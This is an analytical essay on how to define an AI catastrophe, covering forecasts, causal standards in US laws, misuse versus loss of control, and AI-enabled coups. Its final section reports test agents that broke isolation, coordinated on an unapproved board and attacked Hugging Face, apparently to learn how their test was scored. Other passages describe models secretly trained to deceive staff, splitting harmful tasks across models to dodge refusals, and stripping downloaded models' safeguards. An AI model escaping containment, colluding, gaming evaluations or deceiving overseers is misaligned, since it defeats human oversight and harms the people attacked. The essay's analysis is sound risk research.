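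Culture has so far depended on people to create and pass on stories and beliefs. A belief that ruins the lives of everyone who holds it tends to lose followers. If AI systems write most of what people read and keep many of them company, ideas can spread because they hold attention or suit those systems, even when they harm the people who adopt them.

States depend on taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, who can strike, resign or refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and uses AI for its administration and police has less to fear from its citizens. Some oil states are partly comparable, since a ruler who can pay for the government without taxing many people has less reason to give them a say. Elections could continue, but politicians would have weaker reasons to respect the results.

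Losses in one area make losses in others worse. Wealthy AI companies can lobby the government, the government can change what people read, and people who have grown used to AI decisions may not object. A country that tries to slow down risks falling behind its rivals. In this account, this can happen without any AI system disobeying its owner or anyone planning to seize power.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disagreed in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He doubted that people would gradually lose influence if developers learned to make each AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. People could then ask capable assistants to warn them if this was happening and to act on their behalf. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to take power.

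Kulveit replied to arguments of this sort in a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that critics often solve the problem in one area by assuming that another area still works. For instance, when asked about lost wages, they say that the state will redistribute the profits, but don't explain why the state would still care about citizens it no longer needs.

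Kulveit's reply is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on redistribution alone, but it doesn't fully answer Greenblatt. Good assistants could help people organise as well as understand their situation, though their usefulness would depend on how early people had them. A laid-off clerk can learn from an assistant that her vote matters less than it used to, but she can't restore its importance by herself. If millions of people got the same warning while elections still decided who governed, they would have a much better chance.

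The argument may also overstate how closely influence depends on economic usefulness. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are reluctant to cut their pensions. Laws and habits can protect a group long after employers stop needing it. Supporters of the argument could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, and that nobody has yet seen a democracy in which almost no one's work is needed. The mechanism is plausible, but its strength and permanence are uncertain.

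### If nobody dies

Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe. It qualifies under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions if the loss is permanent and drastic, because both include outcomes that humanity survives. It doesn't meet the tournament's definition, which counts only deaths, or California's, which requires casualties or property damage. It might meet Meta's requirement that the outcome be irremediable, but Meta also requires a scenario that it can simulate, and decades of change in a whole society would be very hard to simulate.

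A gradual loss of influence is also hard to date. Greaves's definition, which compares expected futures, can include it in principle, but nobody could measure the exact day the value of the future fell far enough. A more practical test is whether people could still reverse the change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses this test to separate handing over decisions from losing influence permanently. If voters elect governments to take decisions back from AI systems and every one of them fails to do so, people have probably lost control for good.

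Under this test, the gradual account is closer to Ord's decisive event than it first appears. The process may take 40 years, but at some point reversing it goes from difficult to practically impossible. That point could be decisive even if historians identify it only later, or never.

The hardest case is a society that gives up control willingly and remains happy with the result. People who value self-government for its own sake will call this a catastrophe, while people who care only about how well lives go may not. Looking at a longer time span can't settle the disagreement, because the two groups would judge the same final outcome differently.

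### A century or a thousand years

A 2023 study shows how much a forecast can change with the definition and the time span. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by people in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts. The two groups worked together for eight weeks, reading background material, arguing online and by video, and looking for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

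The concerned and sceptical forecasters barely moved towards each other. The concerned group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute then compared their views on a wider range of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population, and very low self-reported well-being.

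| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Any of the wider set of severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical groups' forecasts shrank from about 20 percentage points for this century to 10 over a thousand years. The concerned forecast went from about 170 times the sceptical one to only a third higher.

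The comparison changes the definition and the time span at once, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. The other answers suggest timing matters a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The two groups also differed by 405 years on when AI would become the main force shaping the future, though they gave almost the same chance of powerful AI by 2100.

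How much the wider definition raised the sceptics' forecast depends on how much of their 30% falls before 2100. If they had spread it evenly, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before then. The wider definition would have raised their forecast for this century about 19-fold, from 0.12% to 2.3%, and the longer horizon would have raised it another 13-fold, to 30%. But people who expect AI to take over only around 2450 probably put less of the risk in this century. If they put 0.5 percentage points before 2100, the wider definition would account for about a fourfold increase and the longer horizon for a 60-fold one.

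For the concerned group, the wider definition probably matters more than the longer period. If most of their 40% falls before 2100, their forecast of severe outcomes this century must be higher than their 20% for existential catastrophe alone. Separating the two effects would require each group's forecast for the wider outcomes by 2100, or for existential catastrophe over a thousand years.

Participants with similar totals can also fear different outcomes. A sceptic might mostly expect a miserable society in the year 2700, while a concerned participant expects extinction in 2060, and both forecasts would count towards the same set of outcomes. The institute also chose only a few participants, and chose them because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent experts in general.

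Early evidence may not bring the groups much closer. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of its top questions to close only about 5% of the gap. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem likely to produce much agreement either, so even a large wave of layoffs before 2030 might leave both groups' forecasts of existential catastrophe largely unchanged.

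## How much the AI must have contributed

The outbreak in the port city was deadly and sudden, but the chatbot was only one of its causes. The group wanted to kill people, a supplier sold it equipment, and officials may have closed the port too late. Whether the outbreak was an AI catastrophe depends on how much an AI must contribute to a disaster for it to count as one.

Existing definitions use roughly five standards, which the table lists from strictest to loosest. One comes from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of forecasting questions about events that cut the world's population by at least 10% within five years.

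| Standard | Text that uses it | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and but-for cause | Anthropic's 2023 policy | The model caused the harm directly, and the harm wouldn't have happened without it |
| Principal cause | Metaculus question | AI mattered more than the other causes |
| Substantial factor | New York's 2025 bill, for harm that people inflict | The developer's activities played a considerable part |
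| Material contribution | SB 53 and its copies | The model added significantly to the harm |
| Any contribution | OECD definition of an AI incident | AI led to the harm, directly or indirectly |

The order is only approximate, because a but-for cause can be trivial. The outbreak wouldn't have happened without the laboratory's electricity supply either.

### Direct cause and principal cause

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as Kasirzadeh quotes it, defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Anthropic has since replaced that version, but it is still a clear example of a strict standard. The chatbot's help was probably necessary, since the group kept failing until it got help. But the chatbot may not count as a direct cause, because people grew and released the pathogen. The same policy listed misuse, including help with biological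 weapons, as one of two main sources of catastrophic risk, so Anthropic can't have meant that any human step rules out direct causation. However, the definition doesn't specify which steps do.

Forecasting questions also use "directly" inconsistently. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares questions from Metaculus and from the prediction market Manifold. One Manifold question requires AI actions to be "directly causing" the damage, and helping a person develop a weapon doesn't count. Another requires damage "directly attributable to AI", which the post interprets as including misuse. A definition that uses "directly" should therefore state whether damage still counts when it depends on a human decision.

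The but-for test can also exclude causes that obviously matter. Suppose the group asks two chatbots the same question, and both give the answer it needs. Neither chatbot was necessary, so neither passes the test. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. US courts adopted the substantial-factor test partly to deal with such cases.

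The Metaculus question covers catastrophes "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". Suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, and a president orders a nuclear strike. The war wouldn't have happened without the AI's mistake, but it also required the president's order and thousands of warheads. There is no agreed way to decide which of these causes was the principal one. The question's title refers to an AI "failure-mode", which suggests a malfunction, while the quoted wording requires only deployment.

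When the LessWrong post appeared, the overall forecast on this question was about 40%, and the middle half of the individual forecasts ran from 15% to 75%. Most of that spread presumably reflects real disagreement about AI, but some could come from different readings of "principally". By June 2026, the overall forecast on Metaculus was 25%.

A separate Metaculus question, on human extinction, avoids the ranking by counting events that would not have happened, or would have been extremely unlikely, without AI's substantial involvement in the preceding year. This test is easier to apply to the nuclear example, but the one-year limit could exclude an extinction caused by a pathogen that AI helped design three years before its release.

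### New York's clause on human actors

New York's 2025 bill covered harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled", which is a fairly loose standard. A separate clause made it much stricter when a person inflicted the harm. Under the New York State Senate's text of the bill, such a harm counted only if it met three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
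- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities;
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The chatbot's help was very likely a substantial factor. For comparison, California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. The chatbot corrected the mistakes that had kept the group from succeeding, which is well above that level.

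The word "probable" is a bigger obstacle. A developer can foresee that somebody might use its model in an attack without thinking an attack likely. If the chance is 3% a year, a literal reading would exclude the attack as improbable, along with most of the rare, severe events such a law is meant to prevent. A court might avoid this result by asking only whether one would expect some users to try that kind of conduct.

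Foreseeability also depends on how hard developers look. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The word "reasonably" should prevent a company from escaping the clause because it never made such a list, but a court would have little established practice to help it judge what a careful company should have foreseen.

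The condition about prevention makes sense for a developer that skipped a filter it could easily have added. It works badly if no known safeguard would have stopped the attack, because the harm might then not count, and the developer of the least controllable model would be treated most leniently. The state could answer that keeping a model off the market is a safety protocol, although the clause doesn't mention that option.

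Foreseeability and prevention are mainly about whether the developer is to blame. That makes them reasonable conditions in a law that fines developers, but poor ones in a general definition of catastrophe, because the harm is the same whether or not the developer could have prevented it.

The clause about an intervening human actor very probably didn't survive the 2026 amendment. New York based the new text on SB 53, which has no such clause, and Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports only a handful of changes to strengthen it. The New York State Senate's 2026 text defines catastrophic risk with SB 53's phrase "materially contribute". The exclusions listed in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* don't mention an intervening human actor either.

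If the clause is gone, misuse is easier to count under the "watered down" law than under the bill it replaced. The risk must still be foreseeable and material, but nobody has to show that the attack was probable or that the developer could have prevented it.

### Material contribution and any contribution

SB 53, in the copy that AGORA publishes, doesn't define "materially contribute". Courts elsewhere have required only a fairly small contribution. In 1956 Britain's House of Lords heard the case of a steelworker whose lungs were damaged by dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The judges let him recover damages because the dust from that source had contributed more than trivially to his disease. California's courts don't have to follow that reading and could decide that "materially" means something closer to "substantially".

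SB 53 counts a weapons case only if the model also provides "expert-level assistance". This describes the quality of the help, while "materially contribute" describes its effect, and a model can meet either requirement without the other. A team of experienced microbiologists might get expert advice it didn't need, in which case the model contributes little. A group of beginners might succeed because a chatbot tells them they have set an incubator to the wrong temperature. That hint contributes a great deal, but it isn't expert-level, since any biology student could have given it.

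The OECD's standard sets no minimum for how much the AI must have contributed to the harm. Perset and Aranda count harm that AI causes only indirectly, including harm from misuse or from uses the developer never intended. Their definition of an AI disaster is just as broad.

This loose standard suits the OECD's purpose. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that governments need common terms to record AI failures, learn from them and prevent repeats. An investigator who wants to learn from failures should hear about minor contributions too, because a failure that contributed little to one accident may be a major cause of the next. The same standard would be much harder to defend in a law that makes companies pay for the damage.

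### Several models and long causal chains

Kasirzadeh objects to Anthropic's 2023 wording because it refers to "an AI model", whereas attackers might combine several models, each of which passed its safety tests. For example, they could give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a powerful model that refuses harmful requests, and the openly harmful parts to a weaker model that refuses nothing. Kasirzadeh adds that software built around a model, or more computing time for each answer, can make it more capable after release. Widespread automation could also do cumulative damage even if no single system is dangerous.

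This objection is convincing, but a definition can easily meet it by referring to "one or more AI systems", as the OECD's does, and applying the causal test to all of them together. In the example of two chatbots that give the same answer, neither is a but-for cause on its own, but the two together are. A rule about one developer's duties still has to apply the test to that developer's model, but a forecaster or historian asking whether AI caused a catastrophe has no reason to examine each model separately.

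Kasirzadeh also objects to the word "directly", because AI can contribute through a long chain of other causes. Developing advanced models might start an arms race between states and so make war more likely. Data centres might worsen climate change through the energy they use, and AI-generated misinformation might gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions.

Harm is just as real when it has several causes, but counting any contribution from AI would make almost every modern disaster an AI disaster. Forecasters use AI to predict a hurricane's path, drivers use it to choose a way out, and insurers use it to process claims afterward. If a navigation app sends a few families down a flooded road and they drown, AI has indirectly contributed to deaths in the hurricane, even though the wind and water killed nearly everyone else without its involvement.

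When the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI model attracted worldwide attention, it affected the value of technology companies by something like $1 trillion. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether that counts as a loss caused by AI. The post's author replied that two of the questions didn't explicitly exclude it, but that their creators probably meant a catastrophe more directly connected to AI. A definition of AI catastrophe is too loose if it includes investors' reactions to a good product.

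Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations of long causal chains and of how models interact, but admits that predicting indirect effects is enormously complex. Even if a perfect simulation showed that data centres added 0.1% to the damage from a flood, people would still have to decide whether that contribution was large enough to make the flood an AI catastrophe.

Another option is to record a mixture of causes instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters* (Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao, 2025) sorts disasters into natural, human-caused, technological and AI-caused types, and combinations of these. If a hurricane strikes and a faulty AI system then sends rescuers to the wrong districts, the disaster is partly natural and partly AI-caused. The paper lists 14 of the 15 possible categories, counting single causes.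 It omits the combination of human, technological and AI causes, which would fit an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

Mixed labels would improve incident records, but they don't show how much each cause contributed. A hurricane would be labeled partly AI-caused in both the flooded road example and the misdirected rescuers example, though misdirecting the rescuers might have led to a thousand times as many deaths. Labels also depend on how far back the investigator looks. Pouresmaeil and colleagues list the 2018 Uber death as an example of AI-caused harm, but note that developers might be to blame in some of their examples. Since engineers had disabled the car's emergency brake, the mixed human and AI label would fit better.

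### When AI raises the risk by half

Even a precise causal standard can be impossible to apply to a single event. Suppose the yearly risk of a deadly attack is 2% without AI and 3% with it. In 100,000 such years there would be about 2,000 attacks without AI and 3,000 with it. If AI never prevents an attack, it made the difference in 1,000 of the 3,000, or one in three. In general, if *p*₀ is the risk without AI and *p*₁ the risk with it, the share of attacks that AI caused is

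(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

AI has raised the risk by half, which is a large increase, but it accounts for only one in three attacks. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not to be the cause, and AI's share passes one half only if AI more than doubles the risk. A court with no other evidence would therefore reject AI as the cause of each of the 3,000 attacks, even though AI caused 1,000 of them. If AI raised the risk to 5% instead, its share would be 60%, and the court would blame AI for all 5,000 attacks, including 2,000 that would have happened anyway.

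The one-in-three figure is also correct only if AI prevents no attacks. AI might help the police stop 500 of the original 2,000 attacks while causing 1,500 new ones. The total would still be 3,000, but AI would have caused half of them. One third is therefore the lowest share consistent with the two risks.

Evidence about a particular attack can greatly change the probability that the AI made the difference. In the port city, the developer's logs would show that the group failed repeatedly, then succeeded soon after the chatbot found its mistakes. That could raise the probability from one third to 90% or more. If the logs showed that the group had asked only for a bus timetable, the probability would be close to zero. The general figure matters most when the logs are missing, for instance because the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own computers.

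A regulator can still define the risk before any attack, using the full increase of one percentage point, without knowing which attacks AI will cause. If each attack kills 2,000 people, AI adds 20 expected deaths a year. A but-for definition like Anthropic's therefore works for deciding on safeguards, even though officials might not be able to tell afterwards whether a particular attack meets it.

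Classifying past events requires a different approach. Someone compiling statistics can count each attack as one third of an AI catastrophe, which gives the right total over many years. A court has to decide individual cases, so it can't do this as easily, but it could adapt a rule from asbestos cases. In 2002 the House of Lords heard claims from workers who had been exposed to asbestos by several employers and couldn't prove which exposure had caused their cancer. The judges allowed claims against any employer that had materially increased the risk. A similar rule for AI would cover all 3,000 attacks, so it would be better suited to a compensation fund than to a count of AI catastrophes.

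Counting by material contribution gives yet another total. If all 3,000 groups got serious help from a chatbot, but 2,000 would have carried out their attacks without it, AI would have contributed materially to all 3,000 attacks, on a common reading of the phrase, but been a but-for cause of only 1,000. Two honest analysts could therefore report different numbers of AI-related attacks from the same records, depending on which test they used.

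AI can also make an attack worse without making it more likely. Suppose a group kills 2,000 people with a chatbot's help but would have killed 40 on its own. The attack would have happened anyway, with 1,960 fewer deaths. A but-for test applied to the event itself would miss cases like this, so the test should apply to the harm above the threshold.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The one-point increase in the example is AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what would exist anyway. To calculate it, an analyst has to choose a baseline, a description of the world without the AI. Companies handle this differently. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks measures added harm against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without comparing it to a baseline, but its wider risk assessment uses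 a concept of marginal risk that depends on what other companies do.

Estimates of how much an AI contributed can differ severalfold depending on the baseline. In the earlier example of ten groups a year trying to release a pathogen, AI raised expected deaths from 20 a year to 200. Suppose chatbots already on the market had raised the figure to 160, and a new model raises it to 200. The new model adds 180 expected deaths a year compared with no chatbots, but only 40 compared with the existing chatbots.

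A company deciding whether to release the model has good reason to use the smaller figure. The other chatbots would still be available if it held the model back, so it can prevent only 40 of the deaths. But if every company reasons this way, the total can rise without anyone being responsible for it. Nine companies could each release a model that adds 20 expected deaths, raising the total from 20 to 200, and each could truthfully describe its own contribution as small. A legislature deciding how to regulate the whole industry can affect all nine releases, so it should use the larger figure.

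SB 53 partly prevents a developer from excusing its chatbot on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot would have provided the same information. Its exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook or a website. In the example, this makes the relevant baseline much closer to 20 deaths than to 160.

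The exclusion also covers only information. The group in the port city may have had a good laboratory manual all along and still failed because it couldn't tell which step was going wrong. A chatbot that works out the mistake from the group's own notes gives help that no manual contains. The developer would have a better argument if the chatbot had only listed the steps. Its argument would be weaker if the chatbot had combined findings scattered across 40 scientific papers, because the combination might not be available anywhere in similar form, even though each finding is public.

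Baselines also change as people use AI. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the next developer could try to rely on the exclusion. Lawmakers could close this gap by making the exclusion not apply to material that a foundation model originally produced, although it would often be difficult to trace where a forum post came from. Statistical baselines have a similar problem. Anterola and colleagues use the early-2026 estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage as their baseline without AI. Criminals were already using AI by then, so the baseline may already include some of the harm the researchers want to measure.

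## Misuse by people and harm by AI acting on its own

The group in the port city set out to kill people, and the chatbot did what the group asked. Someone might accept that the chatbot contributed a great deal and still call the outbreak mass murder with a new tool. On this narrow view, an AI catastrophe is something AI systems do on their own, outside anyone's control. The broad view also includes harm that people do with AI.

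The narrow view seems to be more a habit of speech than a position people defend at length. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a paper by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and a co-author, uses the popular shorthand P(doom) for "the probability that humanity will be destroyed by AI". It examines an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, "they will destroy humanity". A dictator who wiped out humanity with an obedient AI system wouldn't fit the second premise, because the dictator would be the one destroying humanity. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed the unstated assumptions behind writing on existential risk and found the same habit of treating AI "as a potentially autonomous agent".

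But a researcher can study loss of control without adopting the narrow view. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) focuses on one version of it. In this scenario, some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, and some of these develop goals that conflict with human goals. They seek power to achieve them, and people permanently lose control of their future. Hadshar presents this as one pathway among several, and notes that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit covered both misuse and loss of control.

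The broad view has clearer advocates. Two writers sceptical of predictions of doom argue in the Breakthrough Journal that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". California's legislature took a similar view in its findings for SB 53, which refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions". In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) collect scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. They describe these as "resulting from AI", which can include killings by people.

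Comparing forecasts requires knowing whether each one covers misuse, AI acting on its own, or both. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who wrote the 2019 essay on the gradual loss of influence, says the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His forecast concerns AI acting on its own. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a broader forecast from the study by Saeri and colleagues, a one-in-five chance that AI gains dangerous weapons capabilities or causes mass harm within five years. According to MIT Sloan, the study's account of mass harm includes misuse, AI systems with the wrong goals, and the centralisation of power, so the one-in-five figure does not show how much of the risk comes from AI acting alone.

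### Reasons to count only what AI does by itself

One argument for the narrow view is that misuse and loss of control need different remedies. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish four sources of catastrophic risk, each with its own kind of cause and its own suggestions.

| Source of risk | Kind of cause | Example | Suggested remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | intentional | Terrorists get help with a pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, legal liability for developers |
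| AI race | environmental or structural | Armies hand decisions to AI systems because their rivals do | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | accidental | A company accidentally leaks a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defence, better information security |
| Rogue AIs | internal | An AI system pursues a flawed goal and deceives the people in charge | Research on how to control AI systems |

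Checking customers' identities could have stopped the group in the port city, but it would not stop an AI system that deceives its own developer. An official who used one checklist for both risks would probably prepare poorly for one of them.

Misuse by people and harm by AI acting on its own need different remedies. That is a good reason to label them separately, but it doesn't show that only one of them should be called an "AI catastrophe". Arson and faulty wiring also need different remedies, and both cause house fires. Even harms by AI acting on its own can differ in this way. A single system that seizes computers would need a very different response from a slow handover of decisions to thousands of systems, yet someone who reserves the term for AI acting on its own might call both AI catastrophes.

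Aviation is a better precedent for the narrow view. Statistics on airliner accidents usually leave out hijacking and sabotage, because an engineer who wants to know how often aircraft fail learns little from a crash that a hijacker caused. Most people also remember September 11, 2001 as a terrorist attack, not as an aviation disaster. Yet US regulators responded in part by requiring stronger cockpit doors, which they might not have done so quickly if they had treated hijacking purely as a problem for the police. A narrow category can help measure how often a technology fails by itself and still be a poor guide to what its makers should fix.

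The second argument is that if newspapers call the outbreak an AI catastrophe, they may draw attention away from the people who released the pathogen. But the narrow term can also obscure responsibility, because a company might blame a "rogue AI" for damage that its own carelessness made possible. A name for an event doesn't have to assign blame. Investigators can call a crash a railway disaster before they know whether it was caused by a drunk driver, a broken signal or sabotage.

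People also object that the broad view covers too much. Terrorists will use AI for ordinary tasks such as translating messages and booking hotels, so almost every attack will soon involve AI somewhere. This objection would be decisive if any use of AI were enough, but requiring a material contribution already excludes the hotel bookings. Someone who worries that the term covers too much can therefore raise the causal standard, to exclude trivial uses of AI while keeping attacks that would have failed without it.

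### Reasons to count what people do with it

The victims' loss can justify using the same severity threshold for misuse by people and for harm by AI acting on its own. A person who dies of an infection loses the same life whether terrorists released the pathogen with a chatbot's help or an AI system arranged the release itself, so it would be strange to require 50 casualties in one case and 5,000 in the other. People who defend the broad view sometimes argue from this equal loss that both events should have the same name. But the name depends on the cause, since people who die in a natural epidemic lose just as much and no one calls that an AI catastrophe.

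A stronger reason is that many of the same safeguards work in both cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides a catastrophe that could lead to extinction into steps: a hazard involving AI has serious real-world effects, the effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail. Once the hazard begins, the steps are the same whether a person or an AI system started it. Hospitals, vaccines and spare power stations therefore help against both a terrorist and a runaway AI system.

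Some safeguards inside AI companies also work against both misuse and harm by AI acting on its own. The computer scientist Stephen Casper describes several in an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* A developer can remove much of the hazardous biological research from a model's training data, which limits the dangerous knowledge that a terrorist could request or an uncontrolled system could use. A developer can also monitor the actions a model takes as well as the questions people ask it. Other measures work only against misuse. For example, watching for users who keep asking about biohazards doesn't help if a model causes trouble during a company's internal test, because there is no suspicious user to detect.

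Both kinds of protection become much weaker when a company lets anyone download a model's weights, because the developer can no longer ban a terrorist or switch off a runaway copy. Casper says that removing a downloaded model's safeguards costs at most a few thousand dollars, and that a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 models that people have altered to stop them refusing requests. Publishing weights therefore affects both misuse and loss of control, and a regulator who assessed only one would underestimate the risk.

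The two can also be hard to tell apart, because people may start the process deliberately and lose control later. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes cases in which people put highly capable models in charge of power grids, financial systems or nuclear command, and then lose control of those systems. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a case in which someone intentionally releases an uncontrolled AI agent, which they classify as malicious use even though the agent would do the damage without further instructions.

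Some harms involve neither a human attacker nor an AI acting against instructions. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research that would have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. Such research can serve vaccine development as well as weapons. If an AI system gave a well-meaning vaccine team this kind of help and the virus escaped through a torn glove, nobody would have misused the system, and it would have done exactly what the team wanted.

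The distinction between misuse and harm by AI acting on its own has value even though some cases are unclear. But those cases make it risky to use the distinction to decide whether an event counts as a catastrophe. If only loss of control qualified, lawyers could argue for years over who was in charge of a power grid when it failed, even if everyone agreed that the AI system had caused thousands of deaths.

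### Putting both in one definition

SB 53 avoids some of these arguments by covering weapons assistance, unsupervised criminal conduct and evasion of control as alternatives, so an investigator doesn't have to decide which best describes an event. If a model escapes its developer's control and then helps a terrorist make a nerve agent, either the escape or the expert assistance is enough, as long as the casualties pass the threshold and the law's other conditions are met.

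SB 53's three kinds of conduct resemble the four research categories but don't correspond exactly to them. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues would count a closely supervised cyberattack as malicious use, while SB 53 leaves it out.

A third approach defines only one part of the problem. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published a paper on how a major AI-enabled terror event might happen. Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that they define such an event as a terrorism incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damages. They took these thresholds from laws on frontier AI.

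The 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The deaths alone fall far short of the 50-person threshold, but the injuries easily exceed it. If a chatbot had helped the cult produce its chemical weapon, the attack would have been an AI-enabled terror event. It would probably also have met SB 53's definition if a frontier model had given expert-level help that wasn't available elsewhere.

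The definitions share numbers but cover different events. An AI cyberattack on a hospital network that a terrorist group closely supervised could meet the Belfer definition but fall outside SB 53. If an AI system escaped and killed 60 people, the event would fall under SB 53 but not the Belfer definition, because no terrorists took part. The Harvard Gazette's opening question concerns a catastrophe "caused by AI running amok", but Casper's definition covers an event that people carry out on purpose, so it would be a mistake to cite the paper as evidence about runaway AI.

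### When the user is the government

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, covers misuse by heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies. Other discussions of misuse tend to assume that the wrongdoer is an outsider, such as a terrorist or a criminal, whom the authorities want to stop.

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that nobody can seize a country alone. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to occupy the streets and officials to carry out orders, and enough of them may refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the president needs fewer willing people. Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make a coup easier. Institutions might build AI workforces loyal to the person at the top. Someone might secretly train a system to serve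 them while it appears to serve everyone. Or a small group might get exclusive access to systems much better than any others at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

In the first case the AI systems obey their lawful commander, so this isn't loss of control in the usual sense. It also doesn't look like ordinary misuse, because the commander didn't steal or trick the systems. On the narrow view, it isn't an AI catastrophe. But a coup that nobody could ever reverse would be an existential catastrophe of Ord's dystopian kind. If the term "AI catastrophe" excluded such a coup, a permanent dictatorship would count only if an AI system ruled, even if life under a human ruler were identical.

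Secret loyalties are harder to classify. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has a model trained to report to her and to deceive the rest of the staff. The model is outside the staff's control but works as she intended. SB 53 refers to a model that evades the control of its "frontier developer or user", and the developer is the company. Whether the model has evaded the company's control could depend on whether a court treats the chief executive's secret orders as the company's own.

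Many coups would fall outside SB 53 because a coup without bloodshed may not injure 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The Act also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". If a federal agency used a frontier model to choose targets for a lawful military strike that killed 60 people, the developer wouldn't have to treat that as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion doesn't extend to state police forces, foreign governments or federal officials who break the law.

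California had practical reasons for such a limit. States have little power to regulate federal operations, and without the exclusion a company that sold software to the armed forces might have to report every lawful battle plan as a potential catastrophe. A coup would normally be unlawful, so the exclusion would not cover it. But leaders who dismantle a democracy often use emergency decrees, new election rules and friendly judges, and each step may be lawful when they take it. The exclusion is least useful as a boundary in this situation, because the person who might misuse the AI can also influence what counts as lawful.

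The exclusion also applies only to the definition of catastrophic risk. The Act has a separate rule for loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Although lawful harm that a government does on purpose is exempt, a developer that lost control of a frontier model in a military drone might still have to report a critical safety incident if one soldier died as a result.

Researchers can define misuse more broadly than a state legislature can. Hendrycks and colleagues count censorship, mass surveillance and the irreversible concentration of power as malicious use, and they make no exception for governments.

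### The breach at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best real example of how difficult it can be to separate human action from AI action. It caused too little harm to be a catastrophe on any definition discussed so far, so people can argue about who acted without also arguing about how much harm was done.

The attack took place between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the company found that its own AI agents had probably carried it out. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, usually with access to other software. These agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability.

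METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave further details in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

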